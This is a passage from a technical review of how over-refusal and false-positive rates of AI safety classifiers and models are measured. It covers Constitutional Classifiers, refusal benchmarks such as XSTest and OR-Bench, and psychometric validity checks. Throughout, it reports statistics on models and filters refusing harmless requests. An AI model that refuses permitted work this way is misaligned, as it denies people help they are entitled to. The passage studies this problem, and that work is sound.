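The general and expert rates both fell to a little under a third of their earlier values, while the synthetic rate fell to a seventh (from 7 items to 1). Gemini 2.5 Flash has no threshold, so its synthetic rate stayed at 19.67%. The probe's synthetic rate went from more than half of Flash's under the first set of weights to a twelfth under the second. Part of the change may come from the new weights selecting a different version of the probe, because the researchers trained each design from 100 random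 starting points and kept the one with the best weighted score.

### Setting thresholds on substitute negatives

A company that can't tune a detector on its users' conversations has to choose the threshold using other data. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that screen users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic text that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

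An early version prioritized detection and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved method using the same constitution refused about 1.74%. Anthropic then applied the improved method to a different constitution, which covers only chemical weapons. Most of the published false-positive figures come from that system.

The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the classifier that reads inputs and one for the classifier that reads outputs. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on harmless material:

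- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.
- On single-turn WildChat prompts, the whole system could refuse at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

The limit on OR-Bench is ten times as loose as the first one, which is reasonable because almost nobody's traffic resembles that set. The single-turn limit includes refusals by Claude itself, so only part of it is left for the classifiers.

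The researchers then ran the system on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The thresholds chosen using the substitutes thus worked tolerably well on real traffic. But this doesn't show that either substitute predicts the production rate, because a limit only sets a maximum. A system could satisfy all three limits and still add 2 points in production if its users asked about chemistry often enough.

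The same classifiers gave very different results on other harmless material.

| Harmless material | FPR, or refusals added by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

All four figures come from one system, so the nearly seventyfold range is due to the material. The false-alarm rate for real people asking about chemistry falls between the rates for the two exams. Using MMLU as a stand-in for those people's questions would have underestimated that rate by more than half, and using GPQA would have overestimated it almost eightfold. Human experts wrote the questions in both exams, so non-synthetic negatives can also be poor substitutes.

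The WildChat figure may be slightly too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the conversations by judging whether they were about chemistry, and its instructions didn't ask whether they were harmless, so a few of the 34 or so blocked conversations could have been blocked correctly.

The mixture formula also limits how much of Claude.ai's traffic can be about chemistry. If chemistry conversations trigger the classifiers 3.4% of the time, they make up at most about 11% of traffic, because 11% of 3.4% already accounts for the whole 0.38% in added refusals. Their true share is probably far lower, in which case most of the added refusals were in conversations about other topics.

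Larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on both exams when they caught the same share of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore attributes the 26.05% mainly to the classifier's limited grasp of difficult chemistry. If so, the gap between easy and hard negatives should narrow as classifiers improve, and a ratio measured on one generation of detectors won't hold for the next.

Synthetic negatives did help in training. When the researchers removed the harmless examples generated from the constitution and kept only a fixed pool of other harmless text, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. This was probably because the classifiers could no longer separate attacks from the harmless prompts used for calibration, so they needed stricter thresholds to stay within the limits. But the researchers left out "benign" examples from an automated process for writing attacks, because many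 were so close to the forbidden subjects that they made the training labels less reliable.

### The successor and its production rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports refusal rates on production traffic for four later systems, all of which screen for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Model it guards | Rate set on WildChat | Rate in production |
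|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 0.1% for the larger one alone | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.050% |

The first two systems had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. In the third system, a message has to pass through the small classifier before the larger one can block it, so its refusal rate on WildChat was 0.1% or less. Refusal rates on WildChat were 1.4 to 2.8 times the production rates. This error is sizeable but much smaller than the gaps between ordinary and hard negatives, and WildChat has the advantage that real users wrote its prompts.

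The 0.050% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged in a shadow deployment in December 2025, when it ran on live traffic and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the second stage flagged a little under 1% of the messages it received, about eighteen times the rate for traffic as a whole. Testing that stage on ordinary negatives would make it look better than it is.

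*Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts its 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. Both figures come from the same company, but they differ in constitution, guarded model, date and unit, so the drop does not establish a sevenfold improvement. The 0.38% is a rise in the share of conversations refused, while the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a conversation with eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag.

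The table above gives a fairer comparison. The newest system's 0.050% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the system with separate input and output classifiers, although the two systems guarded different models.

The drop in the production flag rate from 44% to 1.74% is mostly evidence about the training method and the thresholds, because both classifiers used the same constitution. The classifier with the 0.38% rate was trained by the same method as the one with the 1.74% rate, but its constitution forbids fewer subjects, so it has fewer opportunities for false alarms. All of these flag rates also include some correct refusals.

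### When ordinary questions cause more false alarms

All 16 classifiers in the Gemini study had higher FPRs on the experts' hard negatives than on general prompts, but a low rate on hard negatives does not guarantee a low rate on ordinary ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) give counterexamples in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*. They took 500 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and Alpaca (general instructions), plus 249 of XSTest's safe prompts, and measured refusals under several defences.

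Their own defence, LADE, examines the probabilities a model assigns to the possible first tokens of its reply. If these are close to the probabilities that known harmful queries produce, LADE blocks the query before the model answers. The table shows the refusal rates with Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Defence | MMLU | GSM8K | Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| LADE | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
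| RDS | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.9% |
| SafeInfer | 10.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 74.4% | 4.4% | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 78.6% | 44.6% | 64.6% | 84.7% |

As expected, LADE, RDS and SafeInfer had most of their refusals on XSTest. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, refused a larger share of MMLU's exam questions than of XSTest's alarming-looking ones. Lee and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, so some of these may be proper answers that contain a stock phrase about responsibility, but such errors are unlikely to explain a refusal rate of three quarters on MMLU. A test on XSTest alone would not have shown that Self-Reminder refuses ordinary questions.

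With Mistral 7B, LADE showed the reverse pattern, blocking 16.4% of Alpaca's instructions and 9.6% of XSTest's prompts. Its XSTest rate ranged from 2.8% with Qwen3 8B to 35.7% with Llama 2 13B Chat, though Lee and colleagues used the same settings for all eight models. An FPR for this kind of defence is therefore specific to the model it was tested with.

LADE had an advantage on XSTest because Lee and colleagues used the XSTest prompts as harmless examples when they chose which tokens to monitor, so they correctly exclude XSTest from their average score. But XSTest was the only hard set among the four, so the average of 1.6 errors per dataset for Llama 2 7B Chat includes no hard negatives.

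### Refusals by the model and by its filter

A user who gets no help may have met the model's own caution or a separate filter. If the model refuses a share m of harmless prompts, and the filter blocks a share f of the prompts that the model would have answered, the user sees a refusal rate of

m + (1 − m) × f

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of the 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* blocked another 3.4%, so users would have gone without an answer about 7% of the time.

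The 3.4% leaves out conversations that both the model and the classifiers would have stopped. The classifiers' FPR on the whole set is therefore between 3.4%, if they would have flagged none of the model's refusals, and 7.0%, if they would have flagged all of them. The 3.4% figure is the right one for deciding whether to add the classifiers to this model. A developer needs the rate on the whole set to compare the classifiers with another detector or to pair them with a less cautious model.

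Published tables can mix queries blocked by a filter with queries refused by the model, without labelling the difference. A filter that sits in front of a model can only add refusals, but in Lee and colleagues' results LADE appears to reduce Llama 2's refusals on Alpaca from 10 to 3. LADE's row probably counts only the queries that LADE blocked, not those that the model then refused. The Llama 3 table supports this, because its refusals (2 on Alpaca and 17 on XSTest) exactly match LADE's classification errors elsewhere in the paper. If so, a person using Llama 2 with LADE would get 10 to 13 refusals on Alpaca and 52 to 69 (21–28%) on XSTest, depending on how many of the queries LADE blocks the model would also have refused.

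Outside researchers have less information, because they usually test a commercial model through the provider's interface, where a filter may act before or after the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals by the models. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. About 5,900 of the prompts were benign, mostly from over-refusal sets such as XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one.

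Jordan's experiment had to separate model refusals from filter blocks because it tested whether an earlier exchange can change a model's response to a request, and nothing said in the conversation can change a block by a separate classifier. The same separation would be just as useful in an over-refusal benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 0.5% of a benchmark's harmless prompts and the provider's filter blocks another 1.5%. If the provider then relaxes the filter so that it blocks 0.3%, the published over-refusal rate falls from 2.0% to 0.8%, and readers may wrongly conclude that the model changed. Similarly, the rate can rise when a provider adds a filter for a new kind of misuse, even if the model stays the same. This matters more now that models answer nearly everything in the older over-refusal sets, as Jordan found, because even a few blocks can make up most of the remaining score.

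Jordan also sent each model the prompts it had refused outside the harmful group four more times. For 399 model-prompt pairs, the new replies included both refusals and answers. A refusal count based on one reply per prompt is therefore partly random, which can change the ranking of two models with similar rates. A provider can also change a model or its filter without changing the name researchers use to call it, so an over-refusal rate measured through a provider's interface needs a date as well as a model name. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's main experiment had a fixed version.

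## Tests of validity taken from psychometrics

An over-refusal score is useful only if it reflects something about a model or detector that also holds for prompts outside the test. Psychologists have the same problem when they test for intelligence or anxiety, which they cannot observe directly. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, offers several ways to check what a score measures, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI safety benchmarks.

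### What construct validity means

A construct is a property that people infer from behaviour and can't observe directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores measure the construct it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea alongside three simpler kinds of validity. If researchers can measure the outcome they care about, they can correlate test scores with it. This checks predictive validity if the outcome comes later, as when a college compares entrance exam scores with grades, and concurrent validity if it comes at the same time. Content validity is the extent to which the questions cover the subject.

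No single outcome defines anxiety, however, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking a test against a theory of how the construct relates to other things. They called this theory a nomological ("lawful") network (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A network for over-refusal might predict that models with high scores also refuse a larger share of harmful requests, and that they refuse less when a system prompt says that the users are doctors. A failed prediction counts against the test or the theory. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have done this kind of checking quantitatively, so AI researchers are borrowing a standard that psychologists often don't meet.

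The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a test's scores, rather than to the test alone. OR-Bench could therefore be valid for ranking models by caution but invalid for estimating how often they refuse ordinary users. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Agreement between two tests then isn't enough to establish validity, since both sets of scores might depend on something else, such as the presence of the word "kill".

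### Two ways to mismeasure wrongful refusal

Messick distinguished two ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the construct also affects the scores.

Underrepresentation is easy to find in tests of over-refusal, the tendency to stop harmless requests. Most over-refusal sets consist of single questions on alarming subjects, so they leave out long documents, pasted code and the later turns of a conversation. Short prompts can't reveal a weakness like that of Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe, which wrongly flagged most coding prompts once they were padded with code.

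A test can also leave out some of the ways a model fails a user. Zhang and colleagues scored replies to FalseReject's prompts in two ways. The first method sorted replies into compliance and refusal, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.53% of the prompts. The second gave credit for partial answers that addressed the question constructively and avoided harmful content, and by that measure 99.66% of the model's replies were acceptable. Its over-refusal rate is thus about 12.5% or 0.3%, depending on whether a cautious partial answer counts as a failure.

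Wrong labels, artifacts, a model's tendency to respond differently to prompts that look like tests, and the judge model that decides which replies are refusals can all add irrelevant variance. Whether a source of variance is irrelevant can depend on the claim, though. Anthropic's early classifiers, for example, wrongly flagged many of GPQA's questions, apparently because they interpreted the chemistry poorly. Those errors are relevant to a claim about how often chemists get blocked, but they add irrelevant variance if the claim is about how cautious the developer made the system.

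### What benchmark designers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They started with 46,114 articles, narrowed these down using keywords and a language model, and gave the rest to 29 expert reviewers.

About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Harmlessness was one of their examples, and "wrongly refused" has the same problem because people must agree on what is harmless before they can call a refusal wrong. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

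Bean and colleagues report that language models wrote at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. They also found that 47.5% used synthetic examples to increase their size, a broader category that presumably includes items made from templates. They warn that such additions can make the sample less representative, and argue that a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling from a defined range of tasks as part of their method, while 27.0% relied at least partly on data chosen for convenience.

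These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the benchmarks tested abilities such as reasoning, and only 8.1% concerned alignment.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 34% specified which risks they left out. Most (68%) tested only single exchanges with an isolated model.

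Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies for proxies. The designer replaces an abstract idea with a set of prompts, then replaces the model's behaviour on those prompts with a number. A synthetic over-refusal rate involves more substitutions. A generator's prompts replace users' requests, a panel's votes replace a judgement about harm, and a judge model's label replaces the user's experience of getting no help. The final number can be wrong even when each substitution is reasonable, because errors at one step carry over to the next.

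### Whether over-refusal benchmarks agree

If several tests measure the same construct, their results should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on FalseReject and four other over-refusal sets, and judged all five the same way. The sets include OKTest, with 350 prompts that they list as human-written, and PHTest, with 3,260 model-written prompts. They used at most about 1,000 prompts from each set.

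| Model | XSTest | OKTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 27.0% | 25.6% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 21.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 14.7% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 15.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 22.8% |
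| Command R+ | 10.4% | 17.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7.2% | 11.7% | 6.3% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Average | 12.1% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 40.65% |

Refusal rates differ widely between benchmarks. The average ranges from 6.2% on OR-Bench to 40.65% on FalseReject, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 8.5% to 58.1%. None of these figures can therefore be treated as a model's general over-refusal rate.

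The order of the models agrees better. The next table gives the rank correlation for each pair of sets, calculated from the unrounded percentages.

| | OKTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| OKTest | | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| PHTest | | | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OR-Bench | | | | 0.93 |

OR-Bench and FalseReject put the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93), although one benchmark's average is more than six times the other's. The rankings from XSTest and PHTest are only weakly correlated (0.24). With only eight models, the 95% intervals are wide. They run from roughly 0.65 to 0.99 for the first pair and from −0.56 to 0.81 for the second, so they overlap.

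The rank correlation of 0.24 depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, which refused the second-largest share of XSTest's prompts and the smallest share of PHTest's. Without that model, it is 0.61. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the percentages instead of the ranks, is 0.60 for all eight models, mainly because Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses so many prompts in both sets. XSTest has only 250 prompts, which also makes the ranks noisy. Llama 3.3 70B ranks above Llama 3.1 405B on XSTest because it refused one more prompt.

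*SSP-Bench* compares more models, apparently 20. It reports that their ranking on its newly written over-refusal prompts had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their ranking on OR-Bench, 0.43 with OKTest and −0.25 with XSTest. The 95% interval for the XSTest correlation is about −0.62 to 0.22, so the true correlation may well be zero, but close agreement is very unlikely.

One possible reason is that newer models have been trained on XSTest or on prompts modelled on it, so their remaining refusals there may be a poor guide to how they handle other harmless prompts. Another is that XSTest covers a different part of the construct. It mostly tests whether a model recognises that an alarming word has an innocent meaning, while *SSP-Bench* contains questions about sensitive facts. The correlation doesn't show which explanation applies. The first would call for a fresh set of XSTest-style questions,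 and the second for separate scores for the two skills.

### Separating the trait from the method

Two benchmarks can also agree because their designers made them the same way. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. Two measures of one trait should agree even when the methods differ. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, including those that share a method. This second requirement is called discriminant validity.

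For synthetic negatives, the generator can be the method and the topic can define the trait. Suppose that two generators, A and B, each write harmless prompts about medicine and about computer security, and that a researcher measures how often 40 models refuse each of the four sets. These rank correlations are invented:

| | Security, A | Medicine, B | Security, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
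| Security, A | | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Medicine, B | | | 0.80 |

Sets that share neither topic nor generator correlate at 0.45, perhaps because some models are more cautious about everything. Sharing a topic raises the correlation to 0.55, while sharing a generator raises it to 0.80. In this example, a model's rank on medical prompts would depend more on which generator produced them than on their topic. The researcher should add real or expert-written prompts as a third method, because two generators can share habits that users don't have. Splitting each set in half and correlating the halves would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

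The five sets in Zhang and colleagues' table don't form such a design, since they differ in topics, filters and size as well as in who wrote them. The average correlation is 0.82 among the three model-written sets and 0.65 between model-written and human-written sets. With eight models, this difference could easily be chance. The two sets that agree best, FalseReject and OR-Bench, are also related, because Zhang and colleagues extracted some of the people, places and concepts for FalseReject's prompts from OR-Bench.

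*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this type, tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They excluded four on which the best models barely beat the median one, and another four on which failure to follow the answer format distorted the ranking. They then compared the models' rankings across the remaining 48.

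Knowledge benchmarks correlated with one another, as did reasoning benchmarks, but reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Safety benchmarks often failed the more basic test of correlating with other benchmarks of the same concept. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe text, and bias, these correlations varied widely and were often zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the benchmarks are poorly constructed, since a safety concept may have several parts that needn't vary together.

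Over-refusal did comparatively well. To compare benchmarks item by item, the researchers used item response theory, which places models and items on one scale. In the version they used, the chance that a model gives the right response to an item is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's position on the trait and b is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version with a single θ per model and another with a separate θ for each benchmark, then checked which better predicted held-out responses. Using separate θs raised the AUC by only 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, and by 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks. For pairs with one of each, the gain was 0.062, the largest between any two concepts.

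That result is weaker evidence for two distinct traits than it appears. Models that are good at refusing harmful requests tend to be bad at answering harmless ones, and a version with a single θ can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues mention reversing the scores of two other kinds of benchmark for this reason, but don't mention reversing these. A single trait running from permissive to cautious could therefore produce much of the 0.062.

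The evidence for agreement among over-refusal benchmarks is also limited, because the item-level analysis covered only XSTest, OR-Bench and SGXSTest (a version of XSTest adapted to Singapore), and one judge model scored all three. XSTest and OR-Bench may therefore have more in common than *SSP-Bench*'s result suggests, or their agreement may come from how that judge scores responses.

Desai and colleagues also ran a relabelling test, which subtracts a benchmark's average correlation with its own group from its average correlation with another group, ignoring the signs of the correlations. BBQ, a test of social bias, scored 0.15 against reasoning benchmarks, so its accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other bias tests. OR-Bench scored between −0.62 and −0.52 against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so it doesn't mainly measure general ability.

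In a further test that covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept. The regression coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. But a judge model scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks, while benchmarks for the other concepts mostly used fixed answers. Format and concept therefore nearly coincide, and the regression can't separate their effects well. A study of generator effects should have each generator write on every topic, so that generator and topic don't coincide in the same way.

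Mixing constructs can also make an average misleading. *SSP-Bench* compares its ranking of models on new harmful prompts with an existing safety score that averages nine tests. Seven of the tests check whether a model refuses, and the other two check whether its output contains offensive language, which favours models that answer at length. The average of all nine had a Kendall correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of −0.016 with the new ranking, while the average of the seven refusal tests reached 0.670. An overall score that adds over-refusal to harmful compliance could have the same problem, since models with less of one usually have more of the other.

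### Whether one score measures one trait

Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined this for HarmBench, using per-item scores from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. A model passed an item only if two judge models both gave its reply the top safety score. The study began with four sets of harmful requests, but models passed 92–94% of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%. The final data covered 81 models and 398 items.

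If a single tendency to refuse explains the scores, a single θ should predict which items a model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted versions with different numbers of traits to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They measured error by log-loss, where lower is better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

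| Traits in the version | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One, with two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One, with three parameters per item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, with no assigned meaning | 0.282–0.287 |
| Three: direct requests, requests with context, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven: HarmBench's own harm categories | 0.255 |

The 0.470 is an unfairly weak comparison, because a simpler one-trait version with one parameter per item scored 0.330. But the three-trait version also beat the best one-trait version in all five splits. Copyright requests differed most from the other items, and the researchers suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mainly on what it memorised. When they removed those items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

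HarmBench contains harmful requests, so this isn't evidence about negatives, but the same analysis would work on any over-refusal set with published item-level results. There is reason to expect more than one trait in such a set. XSTest, for example, includes prompts that use homonyms and prompts about the private details of fictional characters, and a model could handle one kind well and the other badly.

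Zhang and colleagues also show that models with similar refusal rates on FalseReject can refuse different prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those Claude refused. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all prompts, so a good part of that overlap would occur by chance.

### Items that behave differently at the same level of caution

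Differential item functioning is a check psychologists developed to find unfair exam questions. If girls and boys of equal mathematical ability score differently on a question about baseball statistics, the question probably depends on something besides mathematics. The check compares only people of equal ability, so a lower average for one group isn't enough to raise suspicion.

A benchmark designer can adapt this to ask whether synthetic and real prompts on one topic behave differently at the same overall tendency to refuse. Let P be the chance that a model refuses a harmless prompt, θ its overall tendency to refuse, and S equal 1 for a synthetic prompt and 0 for a real one:

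ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂S + β₃θS

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the source makes no difference after controlling for caution. If only β₃ is zero, synthetic prompts multiply every model's odds of refusing by the same factor, e^β₂. With β₂ = 1.1 the factor is 3, so a model that refuses 2% of real prompts would refuse 5.8% of synthetic ones, and a model that refuses 10% would refuse 25%. The synthetic set would then rank models correctly but greatly overstate their refusal rates. If β₃ isn't zero, the size of the distortion depends on how cautious the model is, so a correction that works for one model will fail for a more or less cautious one.

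The designer should estimate θ from real harmless prompts on other topics. If θ is estimated from the synthetic set itself, any distortion that affects the whole set also shifts the estimate, and the comparison can show only which synthetic prompts are unusual relative to the others. The analysis should also account for repeated use of the same prompts and models, for example with a random effect for each prompt and each model. Otherwise, 40 models answering 100 prompts would count as 4,000 independent observations.

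The analysis more often compares groups of models on one prompt at a time. A variable G replaces S in the formula and equals 1 for models in one group and 0 for the rest. To check whether a benchmark favours models related to the generator, a designer could set G to 1 for those models and look for prompts that they refuse less often than equally cautious models from other developers do.

Stewart and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on HarmBench with 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal and compared the two developers within each band. To limit false alarms, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, and chose a cutoff that flagged one or more items in only 5% of those sets. The real data had 13 flagged items.

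When the researchers instead matched models separately on direct requests, requests with context and copyright, only one flag remained. The first result may therefore come from matching models on a total that mixes different behaviours. Two models with equal totals can differ on copyright, and the one that does worse on it must do better on other items, which makes those items look biased. Stewart and colleagues don't rule out real differences, because the narrower matching uses the same items that it tests, which can hide such differences. A designer who compares developers on a broad over-refusal set should expect the same problem and match models within topics as well as overall.

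### How many generators a benchmark needs

Cronbach and other psychologists later developed generalizability theory, which divides the error in a score into parts with different sources. Suppose that k generators each write n harmless prompts. If σ_g is the standard deviation (SD) between generators and σ_i is the SD between prompts from one generator, the standard error of the average refusal rate is

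SE = √[σ_g² ÷ k + σ_i² ÷ (k × n)]

The table shows how the standard error depends on the design, assuming that generators differ by 3 percentage points and prompts by 30. These values are about right for a model that refuses one prompt in ten.

| Generators | Prompts from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 points |

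Writing 9,000 more prompts with the same generator barely reduces the error, while dividing the original 1,000 among five generators nearly halves it. An ordinary confidence interval for 1,000 prompts from one generator would use only the second term, giving a standard error of 0.9 points. That figure reflects the uncertainty about that generator's rate but leaves out how much the rate varies between generators.

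The figure of 3 points is an assumption, and a designer would have to measure the actual value. Five generators allow a rough estimate at best. If their true rates on a model had a standard deviation (SD) of 3 points, the 95% interval for the SD among all generators would run from 1.8 to 8.6 points, even without noise from individual prompts. The average refusal rates on the five sets in Zhang and colleagues' table have an SD of 13 points. That figure reflects differences in topics and filters as well as writers, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark can matter far more than the number of prompts in it.

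Comparisons between models can be more precise than the refusal rates themselves. If one generator's prompts raise every model's refusal rate by 3 points, the differences between models stay the same. Only an interaction, in which a generator affects some models more than others, distorts a comparison. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 point for each model, it adds a standard error of 1.4 points to the difference between two models tested with one generator, and 0.6 points with five. Measuring the interaction requires at least two models and several generators, with every model answering every generator's prompts.

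The formula treats the chosen generators as a random sample from all the sources that matter. If all language models write more politely than users do, adding generators brings the average closer to the rate for polite, model-written prompts but does not narrow the gap between that rate and the rate for real messages. Estimating that gap requires data from real traffic.

### Too few models, and too alike

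Psychologists designed most of these methods for hundreds or thousands of people who answer independently, but AI researchers may have a few dozen models, many of them versions of one another. The eight models in Zhang and colleagues' table come from five developers, and the two from Anthropic have the highest rates on four of the five sets. Much of the apparent agreement between sets came from the difference between Anthropic's models and the rest. Without those two models, the rank correlation between PHTest and OR-Bench drops from 0.69 to 0.26, and the one between XSTest and PHTest drops from 0.24 to −0.38.

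Stewart and colleagues accept this criticism. Their 81 models aren't a random sample, and models from one developer share training methods, which may exaggerate the differences between developers. Desai and colleagues partly addressed the problem by resampling whole families instead of single models when they calculated confidence intervals. They also repeated the analysis separately for 27 older and 26 newer models and found the same patterns. Resampling families gives more realistic intervals, but 31 families still provide too little variety.

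Psychometric methods can also give misleading results because models differ from people. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers extract a general ability from benchmark scores, as psychologists do with intelligence tests, it is largely a stand-in for the model's size. Human populations have no equivalent of a parameter count that predicts almost every score. Kearns proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. It fitted the data better than the psychologists' version, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a computer science approach that extracts abilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. For over-refusal, the dominant influence may be the developer's policy on sensitive topics,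 so an analysis should include the developer as a variable before it attributes agreement between benchmarks to a common trait.

The methods also work only if there are errors to analyse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Ordinary negatives are saturated almost by design. If 50 detectors each have an FPR of 0.1%, they will raise about 50 false alarms in total on a set of 1,000 prompts, which is too few to estimate the difficulty of each prompt or to find several traits. Correlations and item analyses are therefore practical mainly for hard negatives, where errors are common.

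The objection applies much less to generalizability theory, which can treat the generators and prompts as the sample. A developer can estimate how much one detector's FPR varies between generators without testing other detectors.

Researchers can also run an experiment on language models that psychologists can't run on people. Borsboom's definition requires that changes in the trait cause changes in the score, and researchers can directly change a model's tendency to refuse by fine-tuning it or steering its activations. They could make several versions of one model, each more reluctant to answer than the last, and test every version on synthetic and real harmless prompts about the same topics. If refusals rise steeply on the synthetic prompts but hardly at all on the real ones, the synthetic score responds to something that matters little to users, even if it correlates well with other benchmarks.

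## Checking and correcting the figure with real traffic

The most direct way to find a detector's false-positive rate (FPR) is to run it on real messages and have people check what it flags. In a shadow deployment, the detector reads live traffic and records its verdicts without blocking anything. Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged messages, and

FPR = flag rate × share of reviewed flags that are harmless ÷ harmless share of traffic

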